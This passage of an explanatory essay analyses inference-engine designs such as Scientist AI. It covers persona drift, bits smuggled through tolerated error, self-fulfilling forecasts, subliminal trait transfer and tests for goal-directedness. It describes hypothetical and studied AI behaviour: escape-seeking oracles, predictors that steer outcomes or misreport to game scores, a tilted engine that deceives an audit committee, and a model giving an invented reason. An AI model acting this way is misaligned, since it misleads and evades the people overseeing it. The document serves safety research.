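Most of these experiments measure how a model sounds or what it says about itself. For an inference engine, it matters much more which hypotheses the model proposes. An engine could explain the wet lawn in the voice of a gloomy poet and still sample from the posterior, giving rain as the cause sixty times in a hundred. If it starts blaming a spiteful neighbour with a hose without any new evidence, it has stopped sampling from the posterior, even if its prose is flat and official.

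Either kind of change can occur without the other. Ding and colleagues found that long sessions changed how models talked about their preferences but, in nearly all the models, hardly affected answers to factual questions, which were included as a control. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes the reverse. The researchers placed a thought in a model's reasoning trace that expressed hatred of humans and a decision to leave Lincoln out of a list. The model adopted the thought as its own and left Lincoln out, but it gave an invented reason in the calm voice of a historian, so a check on tone would have missed the change.

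The content of a chain affects the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced each reasoning trace with one of similar length from a different question, and on average every model then gave its original answer a lower probability. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored personal details about a user, such as a disability, changed the reasoning traces of all four models tested and made their answers less helpful.

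None of these studies used a posterior sampler. To test one, researchers could sample hypotheses about a problem with a known posterior, at the start of a chain and again after hundreds of sentences that add no evidence. They would then rewrite the hypotheses in the same neutral wording and compare how often each one appears. A difference in these frequencies would indicate drift in content, regardless of the chain's style.

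### Ways to limit drift

Short, structured statements carry less of a character's voice. A promoter and an accountant are about equally likely to write "The company reported a loss in May", so the sentence barely changes the odds between them. If each sentence multiplies the promoter's odds by 1.05 instead of 2, doubling those odds takes about fourteen sentences instead of one. The choice of subject is still some evidence, since a promoter would rather not mention the loss. Instructions alone may not keep a model to this structure. In tests by Ding and colleagues, long sessions made some models ignore an instruction to output a single command with no introduction. Ordinary code outside the model should check the format and reject anything that doesn't fit.

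Starting a fresh context removes both the earlier text and the stored activity. In the two-state example without return, a single chain of 1,000 sentences spends on average 37 per cent of its sentences in character, compared with about 0.5 per cent for a hundred separate chains of ten sentences. Programming agents regularly replace their history with a summary, but this is not enough to stop drift. Across 169 such replacements, Ding and colleagues found almost no average change in it. A reminder of about 78 tokens that the model was an AI assistant, with an example of the required format, did restore the usual manner. But it worked no better than an unrelated exchange at restoring other output formats, so it may not correct drift specifically. The drawback of fresh contexts is that a later hypothesis can't build on an earlier one unless the code includes the earlier one in the new context.

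Averaging several independent samples limits the effect of an occasional drifted chain. Suppose that each chain has a 1 per cent chance of drifting, and that a drifted chain puts the probability of a rise in the share price at 0.90 instead of 0.20. A single chain then gives 0.90 in 1 per cent of runs, while the average of twenty chains exceeds 0.24 in less than 2 per cent. Averaging doesn't help if all twenty chains share a prompt that favours the promoter. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra samples help when they are diverse and reliably evaluated, but can otherwise amplify mistakes. Discarding outliers is risky because a rare hypothesis from a posterior sampler may be correct.

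The strongest protection is to have the Predictor score every statement that the Explainer proposes, as in the design of Bengio and colleagues. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, and queries have a maximum length, so a voice can't build up there over a long session. Suppose a drifted Explainer proposes that the company has secretly won a huge contract. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.1, and puts the chance of a price rise at 0.56 if it is true and 0.16 if it is false. The answer is then

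0.1 × 0.56 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.20,

the same as before anyone mentioned a contract. An engine that simply continued from the Explainer's sentence as if it were true would have answered 0.56.

If a Predictor's probabilities are perfectly consistent, this works for any statement, so the content and voice of the Explainer's proposals make no difference. But such a Predictor wouldn't need an Explainer to answer a question. An Explainer helps a real network, as with the proof sketch for a conjecture, only because intermediate steps can change the network's answer, so badly chosen steps can change it too.

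## What could a character influence through probabilities or hypotheses alone?

A character can influence events only where the engine has some freedom in what it outputs. If only one answer fits the evidence, an accurate engine gives that answer whichever character its network might be simulating. Real engines have some freedom, and the amount depends on the kind of output.

### A single probability

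Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor express each answer as a binary number of fixed length. Ten bits allow 1,024 values, about 0.001 apart. If the correct posterior is 0.40 and developers tolerate an error of 0.02 either way, any answer from 0.38 to 0.42 is acceptable. That range contains about 0.04 × 1,024 ≈ 41 values, and a free choice among them can carry log₂ 41 ≈ 5.4 bits of information.

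An exact posterior would leave a character no freedom, because the prior, the data and the question together determine one number. That number rounds to one ten-bit value, so the character could convey log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The 5.4 bits come entirely from the error that developers tolerate.

A hundred such answers could carry 540 bits, enough for a short sentence, but only if somebody reads the last digits as a message. Thresholds are a more practical worry. If a guardrail blocks actions with a risk above 0.05 and the true risk is 0.06, underestimating the risk by 0.02 lets the action through. Bengio and colleagues would lower the threshold to allow for such errors, in this case to 0.03. A fixed tolerance is also too loose for rare harms, since an engine could report a risk of 0.021 as 0.001. Measuring the error in log odds avoids this.

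Limiting what an AI can output is an old idea. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) studies *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. It assumes the worst case, in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and knows at least one message that would get its users to release it. The paper's *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe.

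Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose designers trust any message of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each, and the ten-bit result might be a message that the designers would never have allowed. They would therefore check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. By the same reasoning, one probability carrying 5.4 bits may be harmless, but a long series of them may not be. The Predictor has no memory to plan such a series, but the same weights produce every answer, so a character in those weights could push many answers in one direction.

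### Hypotheses

Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry up to 156 bits, although most such sequences are nonsense. Even before choosing any wording, an Explainer that picks three of 20 reasonable hypotheses would have 1,140 possible selections, or about 10 bits of freedom.

An exact posterior sampler would have no more freedom when sampling hypotheses than when giving a probability, because chance alone decides which hypothesis is drawn. But bias is harder to notice in sampled hypotheses. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.10 will be missing from 12 per cent of unbiased batches of twenty, so its absence from one batch is only weak evidence of bias.

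A character could propose a false hypothesis, leave out a true one, or word a hypothesis persuasively. The Predictor's scoring deals with false hypotheses, as it did with the company's secret contract. Omissions are harder to handle because the Predictor can't evaluate a statement it never receives.

Suppose a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 has to decide whether a factory may start using a new cleaning fluid. The Predictor's direct estimate of the risk of poisonous fumes is 0.02, because its network has not connected the fluid with the bleach already on the premises. If the Explainer suggests that the two might react, the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.1, and puts the risk at 0.6 if they do react and 0.01 if they don't. The answer becomes

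0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069,

and the guardrail blocks the change. If the Explainer offers three remarks about the price of the fluid instead, the estimate stays at 0.02 and the fluid goes into use. Those remarks could all be true.

When a query involves a record of somebody making a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the hypothesis that the claim is true. If a chemist had written that the fluid reacts with bleach, the Explainer could not leave that possibility out. This requirement doesn't help with hazards that nobody has mentioned. For those, the scaffold could add a standard list of hazards to every query, or collect proposals from several Explainers built from different models.

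Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the Predictor with paraphrases and translations of the same claim to check whether wording affects it. Wording can also influence people directly, because the system can return the Explainer's statements as an explanation of its answer, and a reader may find them convincing even if they didn't change the probability. No one appears to have measured how an Explainer's omissions or wording affect a Predictor's answers, so it is hard to say how large the effect is in practice.

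### Predictions that make themselves true

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it changes the event it describes. Suppose an engine publishes the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. If the figure is below 0.5, drivers buy as usual, and the chance of a shortage is 0.30. If the figure is 0.5 or higher, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and the chance is 0.95.

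| Published probability | Chance of a shortage after publication | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |

If the engine publishes either 0.30 or 0.95 as the probability of a shortage, that probability becomes accurate. The engine can therefore choose between them even if developers tolerate no error. The choice carries only one bit, but publishing 0.95 instead of 0.30 more than triples the chance of a shortage. A character that wanted a shortage could bring one about by choosing 0.95, and its answer would still be accurate.

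*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react to the prediction, probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each prove correct.

A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one, and the log loss used to train language models is equivalent to another. Reporting beliefs is guaranteed to score best only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and in the petrol example, publishing 0.30 gives an expected score of 0.21 while publishing 0.95 gives 0.05. An engine that chose its answers to get the best score would cause the shortage because a near-certain shortage is easier to predict.

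The character might also give an answer that it knows to be wrong. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.21 plus 0.3 times the published probability. Only a forecast of 0.30 equals the chance it produces, and its expected Brier score is 0.210. Publishing 0.15 makes the chance 0.255, so the forecast is off by 0.105, but the expected score improves to 0.201 because the outcome is more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never consistent. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the example, the error equals this limit, 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105.

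With two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the penalty for a mistake must then vary enormously across the probability scale, so a model trained this way might learn to be much less accurate near 0.50 than near 0.67. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated problems with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

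### Removing the reward for steering

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, prevents an answer's effects from influencing its reward. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. Because the oracle can earn a reward only for answers nobody has read, its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

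They trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could see a prediction, the company's actual profit became 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, so when people saw the prediction, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but its error fell to zero only for predictions that people did not see.

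Oesterheld and colleagues instead suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then measuring the new probabilities and repeating. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a consistent answer, which depends on the starting point. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.7 rises to 0.9. The procedure itself favours neither result, but in an engine built from a pretrained model, the first forecast would come from that model, so an alarmist character could conceivably tip the process towards a bank run.

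A predictor can influence a decision whether it gives one prediction or a separate prediction for each option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. A predictor trained for the best score would answer exactly 70 per cent, so that the patient gets no extra care and probably dies as predicted. To avoid this, the hospital could ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without. The best-scoring pair is then 90 per cent without it and something even higher with it, so the hospital withholds extra care and nobody tests the false prediction.

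Hudson solves this by using two predictors and giving each its own score minus the other's. A more predictable outcome now helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the hospital towards it. When the predictors disagree about an action, the hospital acts on the more optimistic prediction. If one falsely predicts that extra care won't help, the other can truthfully predict that it cuts the risk to 20 per cent. The hospital then provides the care, and the honest predictor gets the higher score. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can achieve this.

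Hudson tested the idea on small networks that predicted eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and deliberately let training reward them for influencing the choice of action. With ordinary scoring, their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. When the two predictions came from slightly different versions of one network, it reduced manipulation faster than removing the reward for manipulation did. These networks are closer to inference engines than chatbots are, but they had no pretraining on text and no characters. The main theorems also assume that both predictors know the true probabilities.

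All these results concern a predictor that aims for a good score. A simulated stock promoter, learned from human text, wants the share price to rise and may not care about the score. Two copies of the same pretrained model might both contain the promoter, and then checking one against the other would not expose it. Better scoring would stop training from creating a new motive to steer people, but a motive inherited from pretraining would survive unless it made the model less accurate.

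### Publication as an action

The Scientist AI design tries to take the choice among consistent answers away from the network. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing an answer as an *intervention*, an action that sets a value from outside. Someone else's forecast of a petrol shortage is evidence that stocks are low, but if the scaffold itself sets the published figure to 0.95, that figure is not evidence about stocks, though it may change what drivers do next. The Predictor has to learn to answer questions about interventions, such as how likely a shortage is if the system publishes 0.95. No training signal passes back to the Predictor through the published answer, so training doesn't reward it for the answer's effects.

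The scaffold then looks for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability for statement y given context x, and "do" marks the intervention. For petrol, it finds 0.30 and 0.95. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm. That rule would publish 0.30.

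Sometimes no prediction matches the risk it leads to, and the scaffold can then publish the one that comes closest. This rule is auditable but can still give a bad answer, as Hudson's hospital example shows. A prediction of 70 per cent leads to a risk of 90 per cent, a gap of 20 points, while any prediction above 70 leads to a risk of 20 per cent, a gap of more than 50. The rule therefore selects 70, which denies the patient extra care. It would be better to report both conditional risks, 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, and let the hospital decide.

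Before releasing an answer, the guardrail compares two predictions of harm:

increase = log odds of harm if released − log odds of harm if withheld.

If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. Suppose the harm is an ambulance running out of fuel, the risk is 0.010 if the engine gives no answer, and α is 0.5.

| Published probability of a shortage | Risk of harm if released | Increase in log odds | Decision |
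|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.18 | Release |
| 0.95 | 0.040 | 1.42 | Withhold |

Bengio and colleagues point out that the comparison makes sense only if withholding is the cautious option. If the hospital gives no extra care when it hears nothing, publishing 70 per cent is no worse than silence, and the guardrail will allow it. Small increases can also add up. If ten releases each raise the log odds by 0.4 and the effects accumulate, an initial risk of 1 per cent becomes about 36 per cent, even though each release passed the test. The total budget for all releases that Bengio and colleagues suggest would limit this.

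The guardrail also relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a character that could lower those estimates would make both the guardrail and the answers less reliable. To cause a large harm, it would have to lower them consistently over many queries. Bengio and colleagues argue that their bound on dangerous predictors relies on this being unlikely.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

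A character's influence may reach furthest through training data, because changing a model can affect every answer it later gives. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one language model to another through data unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard outputs containing anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

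The effect is real but fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the *rank* of the LoRA adjustment, which controls how many parameters training can change, and disappears when training changes all the weights. It also depends on the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) being the same in training and testing. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves after training; before training, the rate was 8.9 per cent.

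| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT's name | Same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT's name | Qwen's default | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Some other models, such as Llama 3.1, showed no effect when tested. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks it tried, so it isn't limited to lists of numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 traits and found that related ones transfer in clusters, which suggests that a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss a related one.

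*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on numbers can pass a fondness for animals from one model to another. Instructing the teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student model with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it favor cats. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The same direction has a different effect in a different model, which explains why transfer works mainly between models with a shared origin. Traits that steering couldn't induce didn't transfer either.

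That last result matters here because characters seem to correspond to directions. Nadaf induced reckless advice by steering, and Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the assistant from other roles. Characters may therefore be the kind of trait that transfers, although most of the transfer experiments tested only harmless traits, such as a favourite animal, and all of them used chat models.

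In the Scientist AI design, the Explainer's hypotheses also help to train the Predictor. If the Predictor starts from random weights, it shares no origin with a pretrained Explainer, so there is little reason to expect subliminal transfer. A developer short of time might instead make both from one pretrained model, using LoRA as Hu and colleagues did. That would reproduce two of the conditions for subliminal transfer.

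The Predictor would differ from the students in these experiments because it learns to judge hypotheses, not write them. This probably makes it harder for a trait to pass through the hypotheses, but may not prevent it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* cites work in which a trait passed through the selection of training data, and the Explainer's only task is to select hypotheses. The risk seems greater if developers train a small predictor to copy the probabilities of a larger one from the same family, since the student would then be imitating numbers, as in the experiments.

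How much of a trait could pass this way depends on how much freedom the teacher has in choosing its numbers. Nief and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues eliminated the effect by excluding from training the tokens that teacher and student would have predicted differently. A teacher continuing a random list can write almost anything, while one that reports probabilities to within 0.02 has 41 values to choose from, and one that must report the exact posterior has only one. Targets calculated by an ordinary program, as in the flight-booking experiment, would carry no trait. Where no such program exists, the simplest precaution is to build the Explainer and the Predictor from different pretrained models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also reports a method that detects and blocks the transfer without making the student worse at its task, but nobody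 appears to have tried it on an inference engine.

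## Does simulating a character mean that the system has goals?

Imagine a finance director who has hidden a large loss and plans to sell her shares before anyone finds out. An audit committee asks an inference engine for the probability that the company's accounts are complete, and will order a full audit if the answer is below 0.5. Given the evidence, the correct posterior is 0.10.

Suppose the committee could use either an accurate engine or a tilted one, and both receive the same documents. Both assign a probability of 0.95 to the director telling an auditor that the accounts are complete, so both can predict her lie. The accurate engine assigns a probability of 0.10 to the accounts being complete, so the committee orders the audit. The tilted engine assigns 0.60, so the committee does nothing and the director sells her shares.

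The tilted engine is the more dangerous of the two. It is harder to say whether either has goals, because people who disagree about this often mean different things by "goal".

### Goals that belong to the character

According to the role-play view, which Shanahan and colleagues helped to develop, a goal that appears in a model's text belongs to the character, not the model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to a language model, but sensible to attribute them to characters in its text. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write what David does next, the model has to represent what he wants, but that doesn't mean the model wants the job.

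The role-play position easily explains the accurate engine, which predicts the director well because it represents her goal. The tilted engine is harder to explain. A defender of the position could say that it has started playing the director or an ally of hers, and that the goal is still the character's. But the committee asked a factual question, so the defender also has to explain why the engine is playing a character.

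### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Interpretationists like Dennett don't look for a goal inside the system.

The accurate engine then has no goal concerning the director, because we can already predict all its answers by assuming that it reports the posterior. For the tilted engine, assuming that it is trying to help the director might let us predict which answers will be wrong, and in which direction. This would be a good explanation if the engine were accurate about the weather and other companies' accounts, and was wrong only when the director's sale was at stake. If it overrated every company's accounts, we could predict its answers equally well by assuming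 that it is too optimistic about accounts, without attributing a goal to it.

Some interpretationist definitions of an agent are very broad. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden situation. They ignore how the machine came to exist, and even a machine with no outputs can qualify, because its "actions" may exist only within the interpretation. An engine whose answers nobody reads could therefore count as an agent. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't much help an audit committee, which cares about what the engine might cause.

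### Could something other than the character have goals?

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends the simulator view to post-trained models. Under this model, post-training selects and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues informally define agency as preferring some future states to others, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They ask whether all of an AI assistant's agency comes from the Assistant character. The table gives the range of views they describe and a possible explanation of the tilted engine under each.

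| View | Possible source of agency | Explanation of the tilted engine |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network runs neutrally | The director's traits have leaked into an answer that should be neutral |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | The mechanism picks a gullible accountant to answer questions about this company |
| Actor | Another character who is playing the visible one | An ally of the director is playing a neutral analyst |
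| Narrative | The direction of an implied story | The text resembles a story in which the fraud succeeds |
| Shoggoth (named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) | The network itself, whose goals may be unlike any human's | The network has its own reason to prevent the audit |

The router view is a problem for the role-play position because it allows deception without a deceptive character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so no character is lying, but the user is still misled. The gullible accountant would mislead the committee in the same way.

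Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect most agency to come from characters. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities that the model already has, and adapting an existing character is an easier way to learn an assistant's job than developing a new kind of agency. However, agency can develop without characters, since networks trained by reinforcement learning from random weights have become superhuman at Go without any human games to imitate. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give this kind of agency more opportunity to develop. They also suggest that characters might matter less if the training task were unlike anything a person does in conversation. Giving probabilities for millions of statements might be such a task, although the model could also do it by simulating a careful forecaster.

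In the most relevant experiment, researchers wrote a user's message that assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin came up heads, or a script for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model preferred with each of five it disliked, and swapping the sides of the coin. The post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

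These skewed probabilities come from a real model and appeared in the user's words, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes. Dumas, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the character is steering the simulator, and compares this to a story in which a character writes in a magic book that controls what happens next. A simulated character's words do influence what the model writes next, through the same feedback that sustains a drifting persona.

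Post-training discourages text about poisoning people, so the model could instead be avoiding the text that would follow "tails", rather than the outcome itself. Repeating the experiment with only harmless tasks, some preferred and some disliked, would help to separate these explanations. Also, nobody asked the model how likely a fair coin is to land heads, and it might well have answered correctly. The experiment therefore shows that post-training can bias a model's predictions of text, but not that it would bias an inference engine's answers. That bias in text prediction is another reason to prefer a base model as the starting point.

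Other observations make the shoggoth view less plausible. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook. A base model might do the same, but a network with a strong goal of its own might be expected to pursue that goal outside conversations too.

### The three pillars of agency

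In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system, which determine how much it can change its surroundings. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world.

The two engines have the same intelligence and affordances, since each produces one number for the committee to read. They differ only in goal-directedness. An engine used as a guardrail would have greater affordances because its number could block an action directly, so the same tilt in that number would have more influence.

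Under the Scientist AI criterion, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome over another, all else equal. The accurate engine has a goal in a loose sense, which is to be accurate. But that goal gives it no reason to favour a world with an audit over one without, provided that training didn't reward it for making events more predictable. The committee's plans have no bearing on whether the accounts are complete, so the accurate engine gives 0.10 whatever the committee intends.

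### Would the behaviour change if its effects changed?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this idea into a test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, it finds the cheese with a probability of

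0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it sets off to the left. Suppose that an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. If it starts going left, it was probably going right for the sake of the cheese.

This test alone would count a good predictor as an agent, because a predictor's answers also change when the world changes. Kenton and colleagues therefore add that an agent's response to such changes must disappear when its actions have no effect. If the mouse could no longer reach the cheese whichever way it ran, the cheese's position would stop affecting its choice. A weather forecaster's predictions would still change with the weather even if nobody heard them.

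Changing the committee's rule distinguishes two kinds of tilted engine. The table shows the probability each engine assigns to complete accounts when the query describes the rule.

| Committee's rule | Accurate engine | Fixed tilt | Responsive tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit if the answer is below 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Audit if the answer is above 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ignore the answer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

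Only the engine with the responsive tilt is an agent by this definition. It misleads the committee when doing so protects the director, and otherwise tells the truth.

The engine with the fixed tilt is more like a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its design process is one, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently. They say the same about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished network, in general, does not. So a fixed tilt is a reason to examine the training. If training would have produced the opposite tilt under the opposite rule, it was selecting for the director's success, even if the finished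 engine isn't pursuing it.

Language models complicate this test, because their weights are fixed after training but a prompt can describe a new situation. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. An engine that accepts written evidence should be easy to test for the same reason.

### How much goal-directedness?

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness on a scale. They choose an outcome that a system might care about and ask how well the hypothesis that it pursues this outcome predicts its actions, compared with random guessing. Because an agent may be unskilled, they consider every level of success. For each level, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), comes from whichever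 of these models predicts best:

MEG = max over models of E[ log P_model(action) − log(1/number of actions) ].

For a single decision, each model gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a larger β means a more skilful agent.

Suppose a mouse runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives the mouse's actions an average log probability of −0.50, and random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two actions.

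The same calculation works for an engine. If the correct answer would protect a dishonest director in 50 of 100 separate cases, an accurate engine protects the director in those 50, and its MEG with respect to preventing audits is zero. A tilted engine that protects the director in 80 cases has a MEG of 0.19 per case, or about 19 in total. Its answers are more than 200 million times as probable under the best goal-directed model as under random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, so both engines would score zero if the committee ignored their answers.

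Another of their theorems implies that if an engine's answers can affect the share sale only through the audit, its MEG for the audit must be at least as high as its MEG for the sale. Researchers could therefore look for steering in the committee's decisions without waiting to see who sells.

The score depends heavily on which outcome researchers choose. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score when the outcome is its own output, because researchers can always invent a goal that the output serves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Researchers can also miss a goal that they don't think to test. An engine that did everything it could to expose directors would score as highly as one that protected them.

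They have tried the measure only in small simulated grids, where it behaved as expected and fell as the agent's moves became more random. The measure also requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, which would be hard to do with a real audit committee.

### Consequence-invariant predictors

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give the "all else equal" criterion a mathematical form. They define shuffles that rearrange possible futures while leaving the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping the two results of a future coin toss is a simple example. A predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such shuffle σ and every question that it can accept in both forms,

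Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where σx and σy are the context and the statement after the shuffle.

Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether the committee audits after a low answer or a high one. The toss doesn't affect last year's accounts, so a consequence-invariant engine must give the same answer under either rule. The accurate engine does, and so does the engine with the fixed tilt, which gives 0.60 both times. The engine with the responsive tilt doesn't. Consequence-invariance rules out preferences between equally probable futures, but not ordinary errors. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property, but a useless predictor that gives the same number for everything has it too.

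Their main example shows what the property can prevent. A counter stands at a whole number and moves up or down by one at each step. The engine publishes a probability that the next step will be up, and this becomes the actual probability, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Any forecast within these limits is therefore accurate, so the engine could steer the counter by choosing which forecast to publish.

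The relevant shuffle is a mirror. It swaps up with down, z with −z and each forecast q with 1 − q. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

The table shows forecasts from three engines that try to steer the counter.

| Position | Steering to 3 | Steering to 3 or −3, whichever is nearer | Steering to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
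| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Consequence-invariant? | No | Yes | Yes |

Steering to 3 breaks the rule because the forecasts at 2 and −2 add up to 1.5 instead of 1. An invariant engine can pull the counter towards 3 only if it pulls equally hard towards −3 on the other side of zero.

It can, however, steer the counter to zero. The mirror leaves zero unchanged, so the rule doesn't prevent this, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. With the forecasts in the last column, the counter would spend about 78 per cent of its time within one step of zero in the long run. If the engine always gave 0.50, the counter would wander further and further from zero.

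In a second version of the example, the counter moves around a circle from a random starting point. All positions are then interchangeable, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has. An audit and its absence usually have different probabilities and effects, so there may be no shuffle that swaps them. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection also depends on whether the engine's questions can express the relevant symmetries, but they don't analyse this. They expect a real network to make errors that break the rule, so their safety argument instead requires the training process to be symmetric.

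### Hypotheses about itself

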